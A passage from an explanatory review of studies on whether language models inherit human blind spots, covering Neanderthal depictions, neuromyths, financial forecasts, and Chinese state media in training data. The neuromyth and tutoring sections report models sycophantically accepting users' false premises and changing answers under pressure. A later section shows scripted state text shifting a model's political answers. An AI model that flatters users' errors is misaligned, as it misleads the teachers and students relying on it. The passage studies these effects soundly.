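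$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each kind of output, the researchers calculated the average distance to the abstracts from each year, picked the 20 closest years and averaged them. The resulting dates were in the early 1960s for the paragraphs and in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the pictures.

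These dates are less exact than they seem. If ten of the closest years were around 1930 and ten around 1995, the average would fall in the early 1960s even if the output resembled nothing from that decade. Most of the abstracts are recent, so the averages for earlier years rest on fewer abstracts and vary more, and some of those years could rank among the closest by chance. A simple story about hunting and sitting by the fire may also look unlike a modern abstract because it contains no genetics, even if its facts are current. When the researchers sorted the largest group of abstracts into narrower topics, 82% of the ordinary paragraphs and 51% of the "expert" ones did not fit any of them. Dating a recent museum guide by the same method would show how much of the apparent age comes from popular writing in general.

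The content of the pictures is easier to judge. Most showed slightly stooped, very hairy figures, with brow ridges too heavy for any real Neanderthal. Magnani and Clindaniel compare them to drawings from the early 20th century, much earlier than the date the calculation gave. Muscular men dominated the representative pictures, and women and children were nearly absent, an imbalance that archaeologists have criticized in their own field. But some pictures also included thatched roofs, glass and metal, which archaeologists have never attributed to Neanderthals. DALL-E 3 learned from captioned images, so many of its errors probably came from illustrators and popular culture.

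### When newer research is behind a paywall

Magnani and Clindaniel's explanation is that models learn more from older scholarship because it is easier to get. They themselves could download only 378 articles in full, most of them from 1927 or earlier, because later work was usually still under copyright. If developers face similar limits, a model could learn a view that most archaeologists have abandoned. It would then inherit the blind spots of an earlier generation, much as a model may repeat withdrawn medical advice.

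This is plausible, but Magnani and Clindaniel did not test it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which articles the two models learned from, and they acknowledge that large companies have used copyrighted material. Limited access also wouldn't favor the 1960s in particular. The number of full articles available to the researchers fell steeply after the late 1920s and rose again in the early 2000s, when open-access publishing spread, so a model limited to free articles should have learned mostly from very old and recent work.

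Access may matter in another way, because abstracts are often free when the full article is not. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) asked GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, including those on health care, electronics and agronomy, the rating was lowest for the discussion section, where authors usually explain their doubts. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. A model that had read only the abstracts would therefore see many findings stated too confidently, even if the scientists had been careful in the full text.

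Thelwall used ratings from one model and journals from one publisher, and did not train a model on abstracts to see whether it became overconfident. To test the effect of access properly, researchers would need to train one model on abstracts and another on the corresponding full articles, with the same total amount of text. For archaeology, they could add paywalled articles from recent decades to one of two otherwise identical training collections. Either experiment would meet the fourth test of inheritance.

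### Myths about the brain

Many teachers believe that pupils learn better when lessons match their "learning style", such as visual or auditory, but research has repeatedly failed to find this benefit. The belief is one of several *neuromyths*, or popular misconceptions about the brain and learning. Teachers' belief in neuromyths is unusually well documented. In most studies, teachers accept 40% to 60% of the neuromyths they are shown, and in one, 93% of British and 96% of Dutch teachers believed in learning styles. *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning* (Sparks, 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,200 primary teachers in 11 countries, in which nine in ten still believed in learning styles, multiple intelligences or other misconceptions.

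Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested whether ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 make the same errors. They first asked the models whether each of 20 neuromyths was correct. With help from working teachers, they then wrote practical requests that took the myths for granted. For learning styles, they requested teaching resources for "my visual learners". A model passed if it pointed out the misconception. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to ask either for scientific evidence or for the model to correct unsupported assumptions. They put each question to each model 14 times.

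| Form of the question | ChatGPT errors | DeepSeek errors | Gemini errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | 27.1% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Practical request based on the myth | 65.0% | 66.4% | 51.1% |
| Request, plus "scientific evidence" | 55.7% | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Request, plus "correct unsupported assumptions" | 24.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% |

When asked directly, the models did better than teachers usually do. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about popular psychology. But the models missed more than half of the myths in the practical requests. They often had the knowledge but did not use it by default, like programming agents that can explain a security rule and then break it. Asking for scientific evidence helped only a little, except with Gemini. Asking for corrections reduced errors to slightly below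 the level for direct questions.

The models can be compared with teachers only on the direct questions, because Richter and colleagues did not give teachers the practical requests. Teachers, too, might just hand over visual materials if a colleague asked for them. The models' remaining errors on direct questions may be partly a matter of interpretation. All three consistently accepted the statement that exercises in coordinating movement and perception can improve literacy. The study counts this as a myth, but a cautious reader might hesitate to call it false because of the word "can".

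### Agreeing with teachers or with the user?

Richter and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. The practical requests could also be seen as evidence of inheritance, since teaching websites presumably contain many lesson plans for visual learners, and a model that has learned from them might write similar ones.

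The study's control questions suggest that sycophancy is the better explanation. The researchers also took 16 true statements about the brain and wrote requests that assumed the opposite. For example, boys have bigger brains than girls on average, but one request asked for tasks that suit girls "because of their larger brain size". A model that had simply inherited teachers' beliefs should accept the popular myths much more often than the reversed facts. The average error rates were almost the same, about 61% for the myths and 64% for the reversed facts. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the reversed facts are themselves common misconceptions, such as the idea that creative work uses only the right half of the brain. But it suggests that the models would accept many kinds of false assumption, whether or not teachers shared them.

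Other research on teaching supports this. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025), on Punya Mishra's blog, describes an experiment in which models helped students check their work. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when a student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. The effect was much larger for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, than for GPT-4o. A later position paper by Kasneci and Kasneci, *Sycophancy Is an Educational Safety Risk*, argues that models can also give way to social pressure, such as a student's claim that "my notes say I'm right". In these cases, the error comes from the user, so the model doesn't need to have learned it in training.

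Sycophancy could still make a profession's blind spots worse. A teacher who believes in learning styles will ask for materials tailored to different styles, and a model that complies gives the teacher no reason to doubt the idea. Telling the model to correct unsupported assumptions helps, but a teacher who doesn't suspect a mistake is unlikely to do so. Developers could include that instruction by default, but even with it, the models missed between 14% and 24% of the myths.

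To test whether the models have also inherited the myths, researchers could use prompts that don't mention them. For example, they could ask for a lesson on fractions for a mixed class and count how often the model brings up visual and auditory learners. Sycophancy couldn't explain this error, because the user never suggested it. If the model did bring them up, researchers could then train one version with the teaching websites that recommend learning styles and one without, and compare the lessons.

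## The financial press: forecasts built on its articles and gaps in its coverage

Financial forecasts are easy to check without relying on economists' judgment, because share prices, company earnings and inflation figures eventually become public. Surveys, some of which have run for decades, also record what investors and professional forecasters expected at the time. Researchers have used these records to study two possible blind spots. One is a shared misjudgment, such as expecting a rising stock market to keep rising. The other is an omission, such as the lack of news about most Chinese companies in US business journalism, which may carry over to a model that learned from those articles.

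### Expectations built from headlines

For *The Ghost in the Machine* (2023), Bybee drew 300 random articles a month from *The Wall Street Journal* for the years 1984 to 2021. Bybee gave GPT-3.5 each headline and asked whether the news would increase or decrease the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, then asked the same about 13 economic quantities, such as consumer prices and industrial production. GPT-3.5 could answer "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain". For example, it predicted that a 1989 agreement to open Japan's mobile phone market to US companies would raise US share prices and lower consumer prices.

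Bybee then turned the answers for each period into a single score:

$$\text{balance}=\frac{\text{increases}-\text{decreases}}{\text{increases}+\text{decreases}}$$

If GPT-3.5 answered "increase" for 60 headlines, "decrease" for 100 and "uncertain" for 140, the balance would be −40/160, or −0.25.

These scores roughly tracked several surveys. Using three-month averages, Bybee found a correlation of 0.59 with the stock market expectations of US finance chiefs and 0.35 with those of individual investors. In earlier research, different surveys of people's stock market expectations had an average correlation of 0.43, so GPT-3.5 matched the surveys about as well as they match one another. The scores matched the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers the wider economy, less closely. The overall correlation was 0.26 with changes in the economists' forecasts and 0.07 with the forecasts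 themselves. Headlines contain mostly new information, so they should track the changes better.

A later study, *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), simulated individual finance chiefs and compared the model's answers with 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025. It reports a reasonable match, which improved as the prompt included more information. When a company's finance chief had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included those answers, which must have made the next one easier to predict.

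The people in a survey may have been right, so a model that matches their answers is not necessarily wrong. Economists call expectations *rational* when people use all the available information, so that nothing known at the time could have predicted their mistakes. Bybee also claims that GPT-3.5's expectations depart from this standard in the same ways as people's.

### Under-reaction and extrapolation

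Suppose economists expect inflation of 2% next year, then news arrives that justifies a forecast of 3%. If they raise their forecast only to 2.5%, they have *under-reacted*, and inflation will on average turn out half a point higher than they forecast. If the news had justified a forecast of 1% and they had lowered theirs only to 1.5%, inflation would on average turn out half a point lower than they forecast. In both cases, the error has the same sign as the revision, so anyone who knew the revision could have improved the forecast.

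Coibion and Gorodnichenko turned this into a regression:

$$x_{t+h}-F_t x_{t+h}=\alpha+\beta\,\big(F_t x_{t+h}-F_{t-1}x_{t+h}\big)+\text{noise}$$

Here *x<sub>t+h</sub>* is the outcome and *F<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t+h</sub>* is the forecast of it made at time *t*. The left side is the forecast error and the bracket contains the revision. In the example, *β* is 0.5/0.5 = 1. It would have been 0 if the economists had raised their forecast straight to 3%. If they had raised it to 4%, the revision would have been 2 points and the error −1 point, giving a *β* of −0.5. Positive values therefore indicate under-reaction and negative values over-reaction.

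Across all the series, Bybee found a correlation of 0.12 between the professional forecasters' errors and their revisions, which was not statistically significant. The correlation between their errors and GPT-3.5's expectations was 0.14, which was significant. Bybee concludes that GPT-3.5 matches the under-reaction that other researchers have found in surveys of professional forecasters.

However, this second calculation still uses the economists' forecast errors. When GPT-3.5 read the headlines as pointing upward, outcomes tended to be higher than the economists had forecast, so the economists had apparently not made full use of the news. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 under-reacted as well, because a model that read the news perfectly would produce the same pattern. GPT-3.5 also has no forecast error to measure, since its expectations are balances of headlines and not percentages of inflation.

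Under-reaction in a survey average need not be a blind spot, because a blind spot has to be an error that most members of a community make themselves. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) notes that individual forecasts tend to over-react to news that concerns only the individual, while average forecasts under-react to news about the whole economy. If half of all economists notice a piece of news this quarter and fully revise their forecasts, the average moves only half as far as it should, even though nobody under-reacted to anything they had seen.

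The evidence is better for *extrapolation*, the habit of expecting recent trends to continue. Suppose stocks return 8% in an average year, whatever happened the year before. An investor who extrapolates might expect 12% after a year when stocks returned 20%, and 3% after a year when they lost 7%. To detect the habit, researchers check whether expectations rise after good years. Higher expectations would be justified if good years tended to follow good years, so researchers also check whether high returns follow high expectations.

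GPT-3.5's stock market expectations had a correlation of 0.32 with returns over the previous 12 months, compared with 0.17 for the individual investors in the survey. Over the shorter period covered by the survey of finance chiefs, the correlations were 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for the finance chiefs, neither clearly different from zero. High expectations tended to be followed by low returns, for both GPT-3.5 and the survey respondents. Later returns provide a test of the model's own expectations, so GPT-3.5 and the individual investors seem to have made a similar error in the same direction.

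### Does the error come from the press or from the model?

Bybee's experiment put the news in the prompt, which makes the result hard to interpret. Newspapers probably print more cheerful headlines after a good year for stocks, so a program that only counted cheerful words would also appear to extrapolate from past returns, even if it had learned nothing about markets.

To extend the expectations back to 1900, Bybee trained a simpler model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and applied it to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. A single common component explained 85.1% of the variation in expectations across all the series. Perhaps the models mostly responded to whether the news was good or bad, regardless of the question.

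The surveys cover investors, finance chiefs and forecasters, but not journalists. So even if GPT-3.5 has learned to extrapolate from financial text, we can't tell from Bybee's comparison whether reporters extrapolate more than other people who write about markets.

The finance scholar Aditya Chaudhry proposed ways to separate the causes. Chaudhry (2025), in a discussion of *The Ghost in the Machine*, describes a forecast as a weighted average:

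$$\text{forecast}=\theta\cdot\text{signal}+(1-\theta)\cdot\text{prior}$$

The prior is the model's forecast before it is given any news, and *θ* is the weight of the news in its final forecast. To find the prior, researchers could give the model celebrity gossip and force it to choose between "increase" and "decrease". To see what affects its forecasts, they could write some headlines in which share prices have soared but companies' cash flows have grown slowly, and others in which the reverse is true. Both tests are easy to run, and either would reveal more about the model than another comparison with a survey.

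A more recent experiment, in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), left out the news and asked Qwen3-32B to forecast series of numbers from their past values alone, as an earlier experiment had done with people. Each value in a series was *ρ* times the previous value plus random noise. When *ρ* is 0, the latest value contains no information about the next one, and the best forecast is the average. The model over-reacted at every value of *ρ*. Its over-reaction shrank steadily as *ρ* rose, from a *β* of −0.46 when *ρ* was 0 to −0.26 when *ρ* was 1. People had shown the same pattern, over-reacting most when past values were least informative.

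Gao and colleagues then gave the model a year of monthly returns for large US companies, without names or dates. If one company had returned 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, the model's forecast for it was about 4 points higher. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly. So a model can extrapolate from returns alone, and Bybee's result may not come from the headlines.

Gao and colleagues think the model learned the habit from financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums, and that human raters may have reinforced it in post-training. They did not test this by varying either kind of training. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to continue all kinds of sequences extends trends in any series of numbers, even if it has never read about shares. The researchers removed most of the error by training the model further on correct forecasts, but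 this doesn't show where the error came from, because correct examples can remove an error whatever its source.

There is direct evidence that one mistake came from the model's reading. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, repeated Bybee's exercise with *Wall Street Journal* articles and a small model, Gemma-2-9B. Its forecasts were broadly similar to GPT-3.5's except for the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. During the 2008 financial crisis, professional forecasters expected this rate to fall, but Gemma predicted a rise. Its explanation cited investors fleeing to safety but not the central bank's rate cuts.

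Chen and colleagues used a method that splits a model's internal activity into features, each linked to a concept, which researchers can strengthen or weaken. When they strengthened a feature linked to central banks' bond purchases, Gemma predicted a fall in the rate and mentioned the central bank's response. The articles were the same with and without this change, so they must have contained enough information for the right answer. The economists had not made Gemma's mistake, so this is not a case of inheritance.

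### Simulated forecasters who avoided a human error

In another experiment, a model made smaller errors than the people it was imitating. For *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) collected public information about the economists in the survey, such as their degrees, jobs and employers. They gave GPT-4o mini one of these profiles at a time and had it answer the survey for each quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt included the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from past surveys.

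The simulated forecasts were close to the real ones but usually more accurate, except for the current quarter. The two differed most on inflation, but also notably on short-term US interest rates, which stayed near zero for years after the financial crisis. The economists kept forecasting that rates would soon rise, while the simulated forecasts showed no change until the increases that began in 2015. The economists' mistake fits the definition of a blind spot, and the model did not repeat it.

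The model needed past median human forecasts and current data to forecast well. Without them, its average error for real GDP was 53% to more than 700% higher, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. Leaving out only the personal profiles made little difference. Hansen and colleagues argue that the model extracts the information in past human forecasts but avoids their biases and random errors.

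This contradicts Bybee less directly than it might seem to. GPT-3.5 saw one headline at a time and had to guess a direction, while GPT-4o mini started with recent figures and an expert consensus. The accuracy comparison also measured how large the errors were, not whether revisions could predict them, and a forecaster can be more accurate than the consensus and still under-react. Still, the experiment shows that a model told to answer as a member of a profession will not necessarily repeat that profession's mistakes.

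### When the model already knows the outcome

The forecasts of near-zero interest rates may instead result from *look-ahead bias*, which occurs when a model's "forecast" draws on information from after the forecast date. GPT-4o mini learned from text written long after 2015, and some of that text must have described what happened to interest rates.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) give an example in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to produce ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its share price rose by as much as 318% the next day. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A correct forecast from the original headline would therefore not have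 been evidence of good judgment, because the model could have recalled the outcome.

To measure the problem, the researchers asked the same question about many companies and dates and allowed the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". Their score is

$$\text{LAP}=P(\text{up})+P(\text{down})$$

The score is the probability that the model commits to an answer when it has only its memory to rely on. The average score was well above zero for the years in the model's training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the data ended. The model's signal from headlines also predicted share prices better where the score was high. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score strengthened the link between that signal and the next day's return by about a third.

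Hansen and colleagues tried to rule out look-ahead bias by asking GPT-4o mini to recall past economic figures. Its errors for real GDP were 38 times as large as when it estimated the current quarter from data. But a model that can't recall a GDP figure may still have picked up from its training data that interest rates stayed low, much as Llama had picked up that Kodak's price rose. The researchers also tested forecasts for 2024, after the model's training data ended, though four quarters are too few to rule the bias in or out. The median human forecast for that year was often more accurate than the median simulated one, but the best simulated forecasters generally had smaller errors than the best humans.

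Bybee's study is less vulnerable to look-ahead bias. Bybee points out that a model trained on later outcomes should make fewer mistakes, so the bias would hide errors in the model's expectations rather than create them. But GPT-3.5's training data may also have included many later accounts of how optimistic investors were in 1999. Bybee therefore repeated the comparison with articles published between September 2021 and March 2023, after the training data ended, and the correlations with the surveys were about as high as before. This test covered 79 weeks of the investor survey but only five quarters of the survey of forecasters.

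Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias. They warn against relying on a developer's stated cutoff date, since a model's training data sometimes includes later events. Search tools can also give a model later information, because many web pages change after their publication date.

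A safer approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, as Levine and colleagues did with talkie. Financial researchers have started to build such models too. Gao and colleagues mention one with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens filtered by date. These models are expensive and much smaller than the leading ones, but they could help with the fourth test of inheritance. Researchers could train two of them on the same text, leaving the financial press out of one, and see whether the model trained with it extrapolated more. No study of extrapolation has made this comparison yet.

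### Companies that the US press rarely covers

Kong and colleagues point out that companies that fail or quietly leave the stock market get less press attention, and suggest that models may therefore learn to favor large, surviving ones. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) studied a gap in coverage between countries and measured it for each company.

The researchers asked the American model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. The main prompt contained little more than the company's name and stock symbol. Each model had to predict the share price and earnings per share for December 31, 2024, about six months after its training data ended, so the outcomes could not have been in that data. In a separate task, the models wrote short descriptions of each company, whose tone the researchers scored.

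ChatGPT's price predictions were 2.415 RMB higher than DeepSeek's on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings predictions were higher by 0.399 RMB per share, or 68% of average earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. Its average error was also larger than DeepSeek's, by 12.3% for prices and 67.8% for earnings. Cao and colleagues call this pattern "foreign bias" because it reverses human investors' usual preference for companies from their own country.

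The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had missed bad news. They counted articles about each company from June 2022 to June 2024 in two databases, one of US media and one of Chinese financial media. The average company appeared in 26.9 Chinese articles and 1.7 US ones. The Chinese coverage contained more negative articles than positive ones, while the US coverage was almost evenly balanced. For each company, Cao and colleagues then calculated a gap for negative news:

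$$\text{negative-news gap}=\frac{N_{\text{China}}-N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{China}}+N_{\text{US}}}$$

where *N* is the number of negative articles. With nine negative articles in China and one in the United States, the gap is 0.8. It is 1 if all the bad news appeared in China and −1 if all of it appeared in the United States. They calculated a gap for positive news in the same way.

The gaps in coverage predicted which companies ChatGPT would overrate. If Chinese media had covered all of a company's bad news and a typical share of its good news, ChatGPT's price prediction was about 3 RMB higher than DeepSeek's. If they had covered all of the good news and a typical share of the bad, ChatGPT's prediction was about 0.7 RMB lower. Earnings predictions showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and most of the difference between the two models' earnings predictions remained after the researchers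 accounted for news coverage.

Cao and colleagues argue that nobody can know the direction of such a bias in advance, because it depends on what the training text leaves out, and developers don't disclose their training text. ChatGPT was too optimistic on average because US media had missed more bad news than good news about these companies. The balance could be different for another country or another pair of models. But a bank that counted local and foreign articles about a company, as the researchers did, could at least guess which way a model was likely to err.

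### Adding the missing news

A link between news gaps and predictions could have other causes, because companies that foreign journalists ignore differ from famous ones in many ways, and the two models differ in more than their training data. Cao and colleagues therefore ran several further tests.

Some of the Chinese companies were also listed on a US exchange, so more information about them was available in English. For these companies, the price gap was about 30% smaller and the earnings gap 55% smaller. The two models' predictions did not differ significantly for 5,844 US companies, which both models' training data probably covered well. The researchers also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names and again found no significant difference, so a Chinese name alone doesn't make ChatGPT's predictions optimistic.

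In the most direct test, the researchers added summaries of all the Chinese news articles about each company to the prompt, and the difference between the models disappeared. ChatGPT lowered its price predictions by about 3.2 RMB on average, while DeepSeek's hardly changed, as one would expect if DeepSeek had already learned much of this news in training.

The table shows how far ChatGPT's predictions exceeded DeepSeek's for the Chinese companies under different conditions.

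| Condition | Price gap (RMB) | Earnings gap (RMB per share) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 2.42 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Prompt in Mandarin | 1.52 | 0.25 | Yes |
| ChatGPT-5 nano instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | 1.66 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Predictions for a year ahead | 1.85 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Web search allowed | 0.53 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Chinese news in the prompt | −0.80 | 0.02 | No |

Web search removed about three quarters of the gap. Cao and colleagues think the rest remained because a search returns a mixture of relevant and irrelevant pages, while their own summaries were all about the right company.

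They also conclude that the Chinese news was absent from ChatGPT's training text and not just poorly remembered. They argue that if ChatGPT had learned the news weakly, its old beliefs would have competed with the summaries and left part of the gap in place. This seems too strong, because dozens of summaries in a prompt may outweigh whatever a model remembers about a little-known manufacturer. The finding that an omission caused the difference holds either way, since news that a model has barely retained is also effectively missing.

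This is one of the stronger cases so far by the four tests of inheritance. Share prices and earnings provide an independent measure of the truth, the article counts measure how much news is missing, and ChatGPT's predictions err in the direction you would expect from that gap. But the researchers changed the prompts, not the models' training text. They also had to assume that ChatGPT learned mainly from US media and DeepSeek more from Chinese media. That is likely, but nobody outside the two companies can check it.

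### Objections to the foreign-bias study

In a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Bohui Zhang, a finance scholar in Shenzhen, found the evidence convincing but raised several problems. Zhang (2026) calculated from the published results that DeepSeek's average price error was about 8.8 RMB, more than 40% of the average prediction, and that ChatGPT's was larger still. The difference between the models is therefore small compared with either model's error. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's average earnings error was about 2.7 RMB per share, while average earnings were only about 0.6 RMB. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, so the 67.8% gap in accuracy may not be representative of a typical company.

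Zhang was also puzzled that the models produced forecasts for invented companies, which might mean that their forecasts don't depend on information about the company at all. A model with no information about a company may predict a typical price. For a little-known real company, ChatGPT might do the same, while DeepSeek might start from a similar price and lower it because of bad news it has learned. This would explain why the models gave similar forecasts for invented companies but not for real ones, and why only ChatGPT changed its forecast when given the news.

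Zhang also suggests that the cause might be users rather than the press. DeepSeek has more Chinese users than ChatGPT, and its developers may have adjusted it in response to what those users ask. The study can't rule this out, but the explanation would also have to account for the link with news gaps and the effect of adding the news. The link is not hard to explain, since users may well ask about the same companies that Chinese journalists cover, but the effect of adding the news is harder to explain.

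The news gaps could mean that US media ignore a company completely, report different facts about it, or interpret the same facts differently. Only the first two are omissions. The study also covers one forecasting date and mainly one pair of models, and Zhang asks whether other US and Chinese models would differ in the same way. Testing them would be a simple way to check that the result is not due to chance.

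Cao and colleagues looked for signs that the bias had spread to people. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, US analysts' earnings forecasts for Chinese companies became more optimistic relative to those of analysts in China, especially for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. The corresponding change for US companies was not statistically significant, but it was about two thirds as large, so the contrast between Chinese and US companies is weak. The researchers don't know which analysts used ChatGPT, and they call the evidence only suggestive. If the effect is real, some of the bias will end up in analysts' reports, and later models may learn from them.

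### Could post-training explain the optimism?

A model may also be optimistic because of how its developers trained it to answer. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, argue that post-training determines whether a model leans toward optimism or pessimism. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. They then calculated

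$$\text{skew}=P(\text{success})-\big(100-P(\text{failure})\big)$$

with both probabilities in percent. The two should add up to 100, which gives a skew of 0. Fourteen models had a positive skew, which the researchers interpret as optimism. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one.

Comparing 11 pretrained models with the chat versions made from them isolates the effect of post-training, because the models in each pair share the same pretraining. Post-training lowered the skew of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points and raised that of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points.

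However, the skew does not really measure optimism. It equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% has a skew of +10, as does one that gives success 50% and failure 60%. A consistent optimist that always gives success 80% and failure 20% has a skew of 0. A positive score shows that a model tends to overestimate the probability of whatever outcome it is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge something like this for GPT-5.4-mini, which gave high probabilities to both good and bad outcomes. Their comparison is good evidence that post-training changes how models estimate probabilities, but weak evidence about optimism and pessimism.

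Even if the skew measured optimism, it would not explain why ChatGPT and DeepSeek disagreed about Chinese companies. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same skew (+10.0 and +10.3), although Cao and colleagues tested different versions. General optimism should also have affected the predictions for US companies.

Missing news remains a better explanation than post-training, although a subtler version of the post-training explanation fits better than the simple one. The skew vanished when a scenario stated the true probability, so tendencies from post-training may matter most when a model lacks information. ChatGPT knew less about Chinese companies and may have defaulted to optimism until it was given the added news. But then the gap should have been largest for the invented companies, about which neither model knew anything, and the researchers found no significant difference there.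 With just 100 invented companies, they could have missed a modest effect. A default to optimism also wouldn't explain why ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose good news had appeared only in China.

Post-training may matter more for errors that both models make, which comparing them can't reveal. The published averages imply that ChatGPT predicted a price of about 22.0 RMB and DeepSeek about 19.6, when the actual average was 19.3. They predicted earnings of about 1.17 and 0.77 RMB per share, when the actual average was about 0.59. So both models were too optimistic about earnings, even though DeepSeek was presumably trained on the Chinese news. They may have learned this optimism from hopeful analysts and company announcements, or from raters who preferred encouraging answers.

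## Journalists under state direction: an experiment on training text

Cao and colleagues added Chinese news to ChatGPT's prompts, but could only assume that its training text lacked that news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training text itself. The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends scripts to newspapers, and both party and commercial papers publish articles based on them. In six linked studies, the researchers traced this text from the web into a training collection and then into models' answers.

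### Scripts in the training text

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both collections state-coordinated media. They searched for text from both in CulturaX, a public training collection with nearly 190 million Chinese web documents.

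To find copied passages, the researchers compared sequences of five words. Two people writing independently may both use a stock phrase, but they are unlikely to share many five-word sequences. The researchers counted how often each sequence occurs in each document and compared the counts using the formula that Magnani and Clindaniel used for texts about Neanderthals, but measured similarity, which is one minus the distance, instead of distance. The score is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two articles of 400 different sequences each reach this score if they share 80, and a web page of 2,500 sequences reaches it if it includes the whole of a 100-sequence announcement. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs, and even among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one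 assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording reached the collection through other websites.

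Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. But they identified the state text by its wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When they searched for Wikipedia's text by its wording too, the ratio was about 12.

Companies don't disclose whether they train on such documents, so the researchers looked for traces of them in the models. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. They counted a phrase as memorized if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 40% of its characters.

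The models had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as large a share as they had of the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were no easier to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single continuation in a sample of web pages, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings. But many of the memorized phrases were political formulas that officials repeat constantly, such as "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", so a model could have learned them from speeches or government notices as well as from newspapers.

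Newer models have memorized more, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment.

### Adding the articles to a model's training

Waight and colleagues used *continued pretraining*, in which a model that has already been pretrained learns to predict additional text. Ideally, they would have trained two large models from scratch on collections that differed only in whether they included state media, but this was too expensive. If copies of one model are trained on different additional text and nothing else changes, any differences between their answers must come from that text or from chance. They chose Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta whose training data had included very little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state media.

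The researchers trained one copy on scripted news articles and a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on Chinese web documents of similar length, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated media. They saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions and answers. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 political questions about China with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training.

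After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more pro-government answer in Chinese nearly 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the training text totaled no more than 3.3 million tokens. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more pro-government, but by less. The table shows translations of the models' answers to one question after training on 64,000 examples.

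| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web documents | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted newspaper articles | No, the political system is "a hybrid" |
| Scripted newspaper articles | No, "China is a democratic country" |

The most informative comparison is between the scripted and unscripted newspaper articles. People writing in Chinese may be more positive about China than people writing in English, even without government direction. That could explain why general web text had an effect, but it can't easily explain why scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted ones from the same controlled press. The matching was fairly rough, though, with topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have contained more about the party and its leaders.

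The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone in every answer would produce a score of 100%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted articles again had the largest effect.

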